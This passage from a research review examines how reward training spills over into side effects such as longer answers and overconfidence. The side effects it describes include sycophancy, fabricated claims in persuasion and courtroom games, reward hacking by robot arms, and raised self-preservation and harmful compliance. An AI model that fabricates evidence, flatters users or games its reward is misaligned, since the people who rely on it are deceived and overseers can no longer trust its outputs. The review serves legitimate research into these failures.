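The fall in factual correctness may partly reflect how the judges scored it. Their instructions gave the lowest rating to answers with five or more false claims and the highest to answers with none. A longer answer therefore scores worse even if its claims are just as reliable, though a patient who reads all of it will still see more errors. In Mahmoud and colleagues' analysis of individual claims, higher presence scores went with more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not with a higher proportion of them (−0.01).

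The same run raised the score on HealthBench, a test with rubrics written by doctors, from 0.21 to 0.32. Responses to those prompts grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and judges without rubrics lowered their overall rating by only 0.24 points. A response may thus satisfy the doctors who wrote the rubric but seem bloated to other readers.

Mahmoud and colleagues did not run an experiment in which absence items carry more of the weight, but they propose it as a next step. Without it, we can't tell how much of the growth came from the rubrics and how much from GRPO's division of each response's advantage by its length. They also trained with only one random seed per configuration. Reinforcement learning does not always lengthen answers, though. When *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about audio, ordinary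 GRPO shrank its responses to almost nothing, while a rubric-based objective with no length penalty made them grow without limit.

### Helpfulness and expressed confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked whether RLHF changes how confident a model says it is. They had models answer commonsense multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. A Llama 3 8B model trained with PPO and a Tulu 2 7B model trained with DPO mostly gave the highest scores. Before preference training, both models spread their scores more widely.

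Reward models are a possible cause. Leng and colleagues attached either a high confidence score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to the same answer, and the reward models consistently gave the high-confidence version a higher reward, even when raters had rejected the answer. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that a reward model penalised hedges.

Leng and colleagues then ran PPO themselves, starting from fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. One run used ordinary prompts. Another used the same prompts but added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn ones. A third used these modified prompts with a reward model they had recalibrated to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The table shows Llama's results on the common-sense questions when it answered without reasoning first.

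| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.8% | 20.8 | 92.6 |
| PPO, ordinary prompts | 76.4% | 17.3 | 93.7 |
| PPO, with confidence requests | 77.5% | 22.2 | 99.7 |
| The same, recalibrated reward model | 77.1% | 12.1 | 89.1 |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence. The last column adds accuracy and calibration error. This sum equals the model's average stated confidence if the model is overconfident in every group, and is otherwise an upper limit. By this estimate, ordinary PPO raised Llama's confidence by only about one percentage point, while adding confidence requests made the model almost certain of everything. On school-level mathematics, answered without reasoning, the same model's accuracy was 10.5% and its calibration error 89.5, which add up to 100, as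 they would for a model that always claimed to be certain.

Ordinary PPO had mixed effects on calibration in Leng and colleagues' results, although they write that it made calibration worse. Across six question sets and two prompting styles, Llama's calibration error fell in nine of 12 comparisons, partly because its accuracy improved. Mistral's changes were mostly small. When the training prompts included requests for confidence, Llama's error was above its SFT level in nine of 12 comparisons.

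The covariance account can explain this difference. In ordinary training, the responses included no confidence scores, so the reward could change the scores only indirectly, through parameters that the prompts share. Once the training responses included scores, the reward could favour higher ones directly. The third run shows that this was not an effect of PPO in general. Only the reward model differed in that run, yet when Llama answered without reasoning, its calibration error was lower on all six sets. The experiment leaves open whether the result extends to ordinary prose, since a score at the end of an answer is an unusual way to express confidence.

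Reward training does not always have this effect. In GRPO runs from 2026 without a length penalty, expressed confidence stayed the same. This may be because the reward did not depend on confidence. A program that checks answers gives a correct answer the same reward whether the model calls it certain or likely, whereas Leng and colleagues' reward models gave higher scores to answers expressed with certainty. The model's confidence may also have hardly varied to begin with, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that GRPO can learn only from the confidence values that a model samples. The measures may also differ, because a model that starts rating its confidence as ten when asked for a score does not necessarily hedge less in its prose.

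"Confidence" can also mean how concentrated a model's output distribution is. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) describes the fall in entropy during reinforcement learning as an increase in confidence. But a model can settle on a single wording that expresses doubt, so a fall in entropy does not imply that the model will say it is more certain.

A reward that ignores stated confidence can make a model less willing to admit ignorance. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while declining to answer always scores zero. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites an earlier finding that reinforcement learning made models less likely to refuse unanswerable mathematics problems. Adding such problems to the training, and rewarding refusal only on them, restored the refusals, so the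 decline was not an inevitable result of reinforcement learning.

### Audience approval and honesty

A company may want its model to win customers or votes, which depends on more than telling the truth. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign messages for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. "Rejection fine-tuning" then trained the model to imitate the message the majority preferred. "Text feedback" also trained it to predict what the audience members thought of the messages.

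GPT-4o judged whether the messages were misleading or harmful. The table gives the results for text feedback, including the share of messages with each problem before and after training. The win rate is against the untrained model, so 50% would mean no gain.

| Task and model | Win rate | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | misrepresentation 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | misrepresentation 2.3% → 2.6% |
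| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | disinformation 5.7% → 7.2%; populism 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | disinformation 5.1% → 6.4%; populism 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | disinformation 1.7% → 4.8%; encouraging harm 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | disinformation 7.8% → 5.5%; encouraging harm 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten side effects were increases, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. In the exception, disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell by more than a quarter while the posts became more popular. Some of the increases are small in absolute terms. Each test covered 1,024 messages, and the number of Llama's sales pitches containing misrepresentation rose from about 23 to 27. The paper's summary reports relative changes and sometimes combines figures from different runs. For example, it pairs a 6.3% gain in sales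 with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but in the run with that gain, misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%.

The experiment has no control for fine-tuning itself, such as a model trained to imitate messages chosen at random. Two results suggest that it needs one. In sales, rejection fine-tuning left Qwen's win rate almost unchanged, at 50.1%, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. In Qwen's social media posts, disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.0% after rejection fine-tuning. Choosing the better of two messages (best-of-N with N = 2) can at most double the probability of any message, so selection alone could have raised that rate to no more than 3.3%. The original rate amounts to only about 17 posts, so chance could explain the excess. If the excess is real, the imitation training added disinformation beyond what the audience selected.

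El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by demographic facts such as age and income instead of by biographies. The gains in win rate were larger on average. Populism and misrepresentation increased again, by averages of 19% and 18% of their starting levels. But disinformation in election messages did not change on average, and encouragement of harm fell by 6%. Changing the audience changes the reward, so side effects can change direction under the covariance account. Because the rates are so low, some of the differences could also be noise.

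Real people preferred the sales pitches of the Llama model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its win rate of 55.9% with the simulated audience. El and Zou did not train on human choices, and they note that real users might penalise fabrications that the simulated ones missed.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with a model that was trying to change their minds. One experiment tested two ways of making Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 405 billion parameters, more persuasive. In the first, the model wrote 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a reward model chose the one it predicted would change the person's opinion most. This reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on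 56,283 earlier conversations. The second method was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The researchers randomly assigned participants to models with one method, both or neither.

| Method | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| SFT on persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |

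Using a reward model to select persuasive replies made the models less accurate. This method does not change the models' weights, so the loss of accuracy must come from which replies were selected, not from a side effect of fine-tuning. The result is therefore clearer evidence of spillover than El and Zou's, although the drop is small.

The amount of information probably links persuasion to inaccuracy. Selection by the reward model added 1.15 factual claims per conversation, and across the experiments, models that made more claims tended to be more persuasive. Inaccuracy itself does not seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. The number of inaccurate claims was also not associated with persuasion once they controlled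 for the total number of claims. Accuracy may therefore have declined because replies with many claims tend to be less accurate, just as hedging increased in the earlier hypothetical example because it accompanied worked examples.

SFT on persuasive conversations instead increased accuracy and had no detectable effect on persuasion, so the side effects of training for persuasion can differ by training method. One possible reason is that SFT teaches a model to imitate everything about its examples. If stronger models such as GPT-4o wrote many of those examples, the Llama models may have learned to be more accurate as well as to copy the style. The experiment did not test this explanation.

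Selection by reward model was less effective on models from commercial developers, raising the persuasiveness of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 by an average of 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies are more alike, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. The covariance account also predicts a smaller effect when replies vary less.

They also compared two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not said exactly how the training of the two versions differed, so this comparison cannot show that optimising for a particular objective caused the decline in accuracy.

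An AI judge with access to web search rated the accuracy of all these claims. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. If the judge tended to mark down obscure claims, it would exaggerate the loss of accuracy in replies that contain many of them.

### Warmth and accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, studied an objective that concerns only style. They rewrote the chatbot replies in real user conversations to sound warmer while aiming to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the training set contained only 3,667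 pairs of messages.

The models were trained with SFT, without a reward, so the tilting formula does not apply directly. They learned to imitate replies that they might rarely have written themselves. The shift in any behaviour still equals its covariance with π/π_base, but this ratio need not depend on warmth alone.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on questions with verifiable answers, and the warm models made more mistakes than the originals. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals',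 so they had also become more sycophantic.

Several checks tested whether fine-tuning had simply damaged the models. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

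In their most informative check, Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same conversations in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral, and fine-tuned Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on them with the same settings. Depending on the model and test, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 below. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of the conditions. The warm models' loss of accuracy therefore came from the style of the replies rather than from fine-tuning on these conversations in itself.

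It is less certain that warmth itself caused the rise in sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues counted validating language as part of warmth, along with empathy, informality and inclusive pronouns such as "we". If the rewritten replies validated users more often, the training taught some agreement directly, and the rise in sycophancy was not entirely a spillover. The cold replies were also more direct and concise, so the two sets differed in more than warmth. Training on a third set of replies that were warm in tone but explicitly corrected the user would help separate these features.

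Ibrahim and colleagues also tested Qwen 32B and Llama 70B without fine-tuning, asking them to be warm in a system prompt (a standing instruction given before the conversation). Errors again increased, though less consistently than after fine-tuning. When users stated false beliefs, errors rose by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama. The two models therefore already associated a warm style with less accurate answers before warmth training.

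## Direct tests of the covariance prediction

A direct test of the covariance prediction has to measure how a behaviour varies with reward among the original model's answers to each prompt, and then how much training shifts that behaviour. Most training experiments, including Mahmoud and colleagues' run with medical rubrics, did not make the first measurement, so their results cannot show whether the covariance would have predicted the shift. Only a few studies have made both measurements, and each has a different limitation.

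### Selecting responses by reward

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the sign of the reward gap predicts whether sycophancy rises or falls. Their prompts came from SycophancyEval, a set of factual questions. In some, the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user disputes the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses that supported the user and 64 that corrected the user, and the team scored them with public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

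Agreement received the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user disputed an answer. Shapira and colleagues then split the prompts by whether agreement received the higher average reward, and applied best-of-N sampling to a Llama 3 8B model trained with supervised fine-tuning only. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others, as predicted.

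The same reward model measured the gap and selected the responses, and for best-of-N the covariance formula is exact when computed on the responses being selected. The prediction could therefore fail only because Shapira and colleagues used substitutes for the quantities in the formula. They used the gap in average reward, although best-of-N depends on how responses rank, and they measured it on responses that a different model wrote to specification. These substitutes were good enough to predict the direction of the shift, which is useful to anyone who wants to audit a reward with few resources.

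The instruction for agreement, however, told the model not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, so the agreeing responses were probably more assertive than those a model would write without it. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models' preference for this style may explain part of the gap, and they did not control for length or sentiment. Their list of prompt templates also includes one in which the user suggests the correct answer. If those prompts were counted, the figure of 30–40% would overstate how often the reward models favoured agreeing with a user's mistake.

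The evidence from reinforcement learning is one comparison, in which a public PPO-tuned version of the same Llama model was more sycophantic over the whole prompt set than the version before PPO. This is consistent with the theory even though agreement scored lower on most prompts, because the average shift also depends on how often the model agreed before PPO. Suppose agreement scores one point higher on 35% of prompts, where the model agrees half the time, and one point lower on the other 65%, where it agrees 10% of the time. The covariances are +0.25 and −0.09, and their weighted average is +0.03, so sycophancy should rise. But a comparison over all prompts cannot show whether PPO raised sycophancy where agreement scored higher and lowered it elsewhere, as the theory predicts.

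### Preference pairs and DPO

Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, made a prediction from the preference data alone and compared it with the outcome of DPO. Take length as the behaviour. In some pairs the preferred response is the longer one, and in others it is the shorter one. Liu and Yan add up the differences in length over each kind of pair and compute

ratio = total over pairs that favour the shorter response / total over pairs that favour the longer one.

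A ratio below 1 predicts that DPO will make responses longer. The ratio is below 1 exactly when preferred responses are longer than rejected ones on average.

This average difference approximates the covariance when both responses in a pair are independent draws from the base policy and preferences are mild. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first response's chance of winning minus the second's is then about (r₁ − r₂)/2. The average difference in g between preferred and rejected responses is therefore about E[(g₁ − g₂)(r₁ − r₂)]/2, which equals Cov(g, r) for independent draws. So if the pairs come from the model being trained, anyone with the preference data can estimate the covariance without a reward model.

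Liu and Yan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six datasets. In three of them, the behaviour was giving a wrong answer to a question, and the preferences rewarded something else, such as a detailed explanation.

| Dataset | What the pairs favour | Behaviour | Ratio | Before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | helpfulness | length in characters | 0.71 | 1,227 → 1,247 |
| TL;DR | people's choice of summary | length in characters | 0.59 | 126.5 → 127.5 |
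| GSM8K | detailed explanation | wrong answers | 0.40 | 36.3% → 42.2% |
| ARC | reward-model score | wrong answers | 0.72 | 52.5% → 54.4% |
| Math-Calc | density of calculation | wrong answers | 0.80 | 36.3% → 38.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | helpfulness | cost based on a safety score | at least 1 | 0.496 → 0.493 |

The predicted direction was right in all six cases. Liu and Yan also varied the weight on the pairs that push the behaviour up, from none to full. On the first five datasets, the behaviour fell when these pairs had no weight and rose steadily as their weight increased. If the theory were exact, the upward and downward pushes would cancel when this weight equalled the ratio. On HelpSteer2 the change passed through zero at a weight of about 0.76, close to the predicted 0.71. On the other four it reached zero at a lower weight than predicted, in the worst case at 0.50 instead of 0.80, so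 the upward push was stronger than expected from the ratio.

The weakness is that Liu and Yan measured the outcome on the training pairs instead of having the trained model write new responses. For each pair, they calculated how likely the model was to produce one response rather than the other, and used those probabilities as weights to average the behaviour. DPO makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, so on the training pairs the behaviour will almost inevitably move towards the preferred responses. This measurement misses any shift towards responses outside the pairs, like the one that lowered refusal rates in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

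### Training a model to persuade

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used full reinforcement learning to train models on courtroom arguments, and measured new responses. It used 1,221 games from an existing dataset based on criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. In each game, a model plays the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence. It makes three arguments to a juror, played by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which gives its estimate of the probability that the defendant is guilty after each one. The reward is the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. In the harder version, the juror is "stubborn" and starts at 10%.

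After 100 steps of GRPO, Qwen3-4B's average belief shift with the stubborn juror rose from 0.49 to 0.86, which left the juror about 96% certain of guilt. Qwen3-8B's rose from 0.37 to 0.86. The prompt told the prosecutor to be honest, but fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In one game, the trained 4B model cited a surveillance video from a pub. Misrepresenting real evidence and telling the juror what to believe also became much more common. The models also fabricated more in two games they had not trained on, one about selling a house and the other about giving nutritional advice.

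To see which strategies the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues listed 42 ways of persuading, 31 of them legitimate and 11 dishonest or coercive. They collected 8,800 transcripts from the two models before reinforcement learning, and an AI auditor marked which strategies appeared in each. Some cases have stronger evidence and some prompts produce better arguments, which would distort a simple correlation between a strategy and the juror's final belief. They therefore subtracted from each belief the typical effect of its case and of its configuration, meaning the model and prompt that produced the transcript. If beliefs average 0.60 overall, a strong case adds 0.10 and a weak prompt subtracts 0.05, then a transcript that ends at 0.90 counts as 0.25 above expectation. They adjusted the record of each strategy's use in the same way, then correlated it with the adjusted beliefs.

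Fabrication, misrepresentation and telling the juror what to believe had some of the highest adjusted correlations, and training amplified them most, as the covariance account predicts. But legitimate strategies, including logical appeals and anchoring (setting an early reference point), also had high correlations. The charts of strategy use during training cover only the 11 dishonest or coercive strategies, so it is unknown whether the legitimate ones also spread. If they did not, the prediction failed for them, unless the models were already using them in nearly every game.

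The transcripts are also an imperfect sample of what the models would do unprompted. Wei and colleagues used an ordinary prompt, a prompt that defined all 42 strategies, and 42 prompts that each allowed just one strategy. With two models and 100 test cases, one transcript for each combination gives exactly 8,800. About 95% of the transcripts would then come from prompts that dictated a strategy. With one transcript per combination, there are no repeated responses to the same prompt to compare, so the adjustment can only approximate the within-prompt covariance. The adjustment also does not control for length, and a longer argument has room for more strategies of every kind. Predicting the size of each shift would also require knowing how often the models used each strategy before training.

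The reward for fabrication may be specific to this juror. It was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so it had no reason to doubt an invented witness. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with real people, telling a Llama model to use fabricated information made it no more persuasive. The courtroom study also used the same model as both juror and auditor, although human reviewers of 30 transcripts agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts.

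Wei and colleagues tried three kinds of remedy, and the covariance account helps explain their results. The first changed the model's starting behaviour but not the reward. They put definitions of the permitted and forbidden strategies in the prompt, and in some runs also fine-tuned the model on 614 clean transcripts. The table shows how much this reduced the number of forbidden strategies per game before reinforcement learning began.

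| Preparation | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions in the prompt | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Definitions and the model's own clean transcripts | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Definitions and clean transcripts by GPT-5.4-mini | −45.1% | −16.4% |

Once trained for belief shift, the models soon returned to the forbidden strategies, even when their written reasoning showed that they knew the rules. Making a strategy rarer slows its initial growth, but training will continue to favour it as long as it earns a higher reward.

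The second remedy subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden strategy that appeared in a game. The stubborn juror's belief can rise by at most 0.9, so using three such strategies would cancel the largest possible gain. After 200 steps with this penalty and the definitions in the prompt, the number of forbidden strategies had fallen by 57% for the 4B model and 55% for the 8B model. But belief shift grew by only 27% and 26%, compared with 76% and 132% in the original runs. Starting from GPT-5.4-mini's clean transcripts did better on both measures, reducing forbidden strategies by 72% and 60% and increasing belief shift by 31% and 48%.

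The penalty reduced coercion more than dishonesty. This may be because it counted each strategy once per game, so a prosecutor that had already invented one piece of evidence could invent five more without increasing the penalty. Wei and colleagues did not test a penalty on the number of fabricated claims.

As a third remedy, Wei and colleagues added a training loss for telling real evidence from fabricated evidence. During the original training, the models had become worse at recognising fabricated claims as false, especially when asked in the middle of a game, so some fabrications may have been mistakes rather than lies. With the added loss, the models became almost perfect at telling the two kinds of evidence apart, but this did not reduce the reward for fabricating, and they used about as many forbidden strategies as before.

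### Human ratings and four traits

PRISM-X allows a similar comparison with people's ratings instead of a simulated juror's beliefs. Kirk and colleagues had 530 people in 52 countries talk to four models without knowing which was which. Two were the preference-tuned models, one was the original Llama model, and one was an untuned Llama model with a description of the user in its prompt. Each person had conversations on four themes and rated each one from 0 to 100.

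Reply length fits the prediction well. When people chose among opening replies to the same message, each additional 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being chosen by 1.57, and tuning had made replies longer. In these choices, the model tuned on everyone's pooled ratings had an odds ratio of 1.31 relative to the original. With length held constant, the ratio fell to 1.02, which left the tuned model almost no advantage.

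For each of the four traits GPT-5.4 graded, one can compare the shift after tuning with the trait's partial effect, which is the change in rating per point of the trait when length and the other traits are held constant. If the traits varied independently of each other and of length, then to first order each trait's shift would be proportional to its variance times its partial effect. The last column gives this product, using the variance left in Kirk and colleagues' regressions after accounting for tuning, theme and participant.

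| Trait | Shift after tuning | Partial effect on rating | Variance × effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 | 4.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 | 3.4 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 | 0.9 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | +0.06 (not significant) | 0.2 |

The three traits that people rewarded all increased, but not by the predicted amounts. Relationship-seeking should have increased much less than specificity, but it increased more. The covariance account could still be right, because the traits do not vary independently. If warm, personal replies also tend to be longer and more specific, relationship-seeking would rise along with length and specificity. Correlations with other traits could also explain the small fall in opinionatedness. Checking this would require the covariances between all the traits among the original model's replies to each prompt.

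The three matching signs also provide little support for the prediction. Random guesses would get all three signs right one time in eight, and the matches are not independent because all three traits tend to rise with length.

A more serious problem is that the partial effects are estimated partly from conversations with the tuned models. The regression pools conversations with all four models, and people rated the tuned ones about 7 points higher on average than the untuned ones. If this advantage came entirely from some unmeasured quality, any trait that tuning raised would still appear to earn higher ratings, because it was more common in the better-liked models. By a rough calculation that takes one trait at a time, this alone could produce an effect of about 1.1 points for relationship-seeking, which is its entire estimated effect. For sycophancy and specificity it could produce about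 0.5 and 0.8 points, well below the estimates, so the evidence that people reward those two traits is stronger.

Two other features of the design weaken the link between the columns. First, the ratings used in training were two years older and were for replies by 21 other models. Second, the shifts compare the tuned models with both untuned models, and the untuned model with the user description scored lowest on sycophancy, relationship-seeking and specificity. Compared with the original Llama alone, the tuned models would have shown smaller increases in these traits.

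### Predictions made before training

The closest thing to a proper test comes from robotics. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robot arms against reward models that score camera images of an attempt. Its theory uses the same exponential tilting, with a robot's attempt at a task in place of a response. In one task the robot had to open the middle drawer, and the unwanted behaviour was opening the upper one. In another it had to place a red cube on a block, and the unwanted behaviour was stacking a decoy cube.

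Luo and colleagues ran the untrained policy, scored its attempts and compared the average reward of wrong-object attempts with that of the attempts these would displace. If the wrong-object attempts scored higher, the researchers predicted that training would make such attempts more common. They tested this in nine studies with full reinforcement learning, and made seven of the predictions before training. All nine predictions held, and the table gives five of them.

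| Task and reward model | Reward, wrong object | Reward, comparison | Wrong-object rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, corrected Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, corrected Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | 20% → 0% |

The corrected reward scores each attempt on images in which any objects not mentioned in the instruction are back in their original places, so the robot gets no reward for moving them. With the same starting policy, this correction changed both the prediction and the outcome. Luo and colleagues also trained policies on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete. On the drawer task, these policies succeeded more often, but their rate of opening the wrong drawer barely changed, so reinforcement learning in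 general did not cause the increase.

The first row also shows why a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to spillover. Robometer gave successful attempts a slightly higher average reward (0.64) than wrong-object ones (0.61), but most attempts achieved little and scored far lower. Training therefore turned ineffective attempts into both successes, which rose by 10 points, and wrong-object failures, which rose by 11.

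Luo and colleagues tested the predicted size of the shifts with a simpler policy that only chose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise, each of which made the robot act differently. Across 26 settings, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. The predictions were only partly made in advance, because the researchers set the strength of the tilt to match the reward gain reached in training.

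The rule also leaves room for judgement about which attempts to compare and what counts as a successful prediction. On the drawer task, the comparison group was all attempts, as in the covariance formula. On the stacking task, it was only the attempts that stacked the correct cube, because the untrained policy chose a cube by its position and could only replace one stack with another. Someone applying the rule to a language model would rarely know which responses can replace which others. The corrected drawer reward also scored wrong-object attempts below average, so the formula predicts that they should become rarer. Luo and colleagues predicted only that training would not amplify them, and they counted the small rise to 16% as a success because training on true task completion produced a similar rise.

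### What a decisive test would measure

No study has yet done the equivalent for many behaviours at once in a language model. Such a study would sample perhaps 32 responses per prompt from the base policy, without instructing it to agree, fabricate or show any other behaviour being measured. The researchers would score each response with the reward that training will use and measure several dozen behaviours in it. They would then compute the covariances within each prompt, average them over prompts, and publish the list of behaviours and the predicted shifts before training. With 500 prompts, this gives 16,000 responses, including about 160 examples of a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time.

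The list should include behaviours predicted to fall or stay the same, as well as those predicted to rise. With 40 independent behaviours, guessing would get 26 or more directions right only about 4% of the time. Since real behaviours overlap, the sizes of the shifts would be a stricter test than their signs. For a short training run, the researchers could use the estimate based on KL divergence, which they can measure directly, leaving no free parameter to adjust afterwards. For stronger optimisation, they could reweight the sampled responses instead.

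After training, researchers would measure the same behaviours in fresh responses to both the training prompts and new ones. They would also need runs with several random seeds and control runs with random rewards. The courtroom games already have a reward that anyone can compute, a list of 42 strategies and an auditor that people have checked. The remaining steps are to draw many transcripts per case from the ordinary prompt and to follow all 42 strategies through training.

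## Transfer to traits and prompts that were never rewarded

Wei and colleagues' courtroom models also fabricated more in games they had not trained on. Covariance on the training prompts cannot by itself predict such a change, because the change reaches new prompts through shared parameters. To find out how far such changes spread, and to which traits, researchers have to raise many traits one at a time and measure all the others.

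### Raising one trait and measuring the rest

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, did this for 24 traits, including cooperation, sycophancy, certainty, power-seeking and compliance with harmful requests. Each trait had 50 training questions and at least 100 test questions of its own, and an AI judge scored the responses from 0 to 100. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version from before post-training, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The team raised each trait in up to four ways:

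- a system prompt that told the model to show the trait
- eight example answers placed before the question
- SFT on 50 example answers, most of them written by Claude Sonnet 4.6
- GRPO with the judge's score for the trait as the reward

This came to 240 runs. The researchers excluded 24 in which the intended trait barely moved. They converted the judge's scores to log-odds, averaged them over each trait's test questions and divided by the trait's standard deviation across questions and trained models. All shifts from this study are in these units.

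In the median run, the 23 other traits moved on average 0.27 times as far as the intended trait, ignoring direction. Their combined movement was about six times that of the intended trait, although some of this is measurement noise, which does not cancel out when direction is ignored. Runs that moved the intended trait further also tended to move the others further.

Hunter and colleagues then asked what would have predicted these shifts. The table shows how well each predictor ranked the shifts that SFT caused, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

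| Predictor of the shift in trait B after SFT on trait A | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for trait A | 0.58 |
| The average shift in B after SFT on other traits | 0.58 |
| GRPO for trait A | 0.42 |
| A forecast by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
| SFT on neutral answers | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
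| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
| The shift in A after SFT on B | 0.18 |

A developer who wants to know what SFT on a dataset will do to a model learns most by fine-tuning a different model on that dataset. A system prompt can serve as a substitute that needs no training.

GRPO for a trait predicted the effects of SFT for the same trait less well than a system prompt did. This may be partly because GRPO reinforces the model's own high-scoring answers, while SFT trains the model to imitate every feature of its examples, including those unrelated to the intended trait. In an earlier experiment that supports this explanation, the same team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ordinary answers from three other models, without trying to convey any trait. Llama's traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers for Qwen3-8B (correlation 0.90) and GPT-4.1 mini (0.71), but the correlation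 for Nemotron (0.38) was no better than chance. A model fine-tuned on Claude's examples of cooperation may therefore also pick up other habits of Claude's.

Some of the shifts are counterintuitive. SFT for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, averaged over the three models, and punitiveness by 0.62. It lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each. SFT on answers in which the model claims to be sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10, the largest effect of a benign trait on a concerning one. The compliance test measures whether a model helps with sabotage or retaliation, which nobody selecting examples of cooperation would have meant to teach. But an answer that goes along with other people can be both cooperative and compliant, and the researchers acknowledge that their examples never convey one trait alone.

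### Training on nothing in particular

To attribute these shifts to cooperation, we need to know what fine-tuning on other examples would have done. Hunter and colleagues measured this in two ways. They fine-tuned three copies of each model on neutral datasets, which were built like the trait datasets but meant to elicit nothing in particular. They also computed each model's "drift", the average shift in a trait across the SFT runs that targeted other traits. For Qwen3.5-9B, three traits shifted as follows.

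| Trait | Drift | Neutral datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Complies with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Cares about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

Care for the user fell by 0.52 after cooperation training, but in Qwen3.5-9B it fell by almost twice as much, on average, in runs that trained other traits. The fall is therefore not evidence that cooperation training in particular makes a model care less. Much of the rise in compliance could also be drift. The comparison is rough because the cooperation effects are averages over three models and the drift figures come from one.

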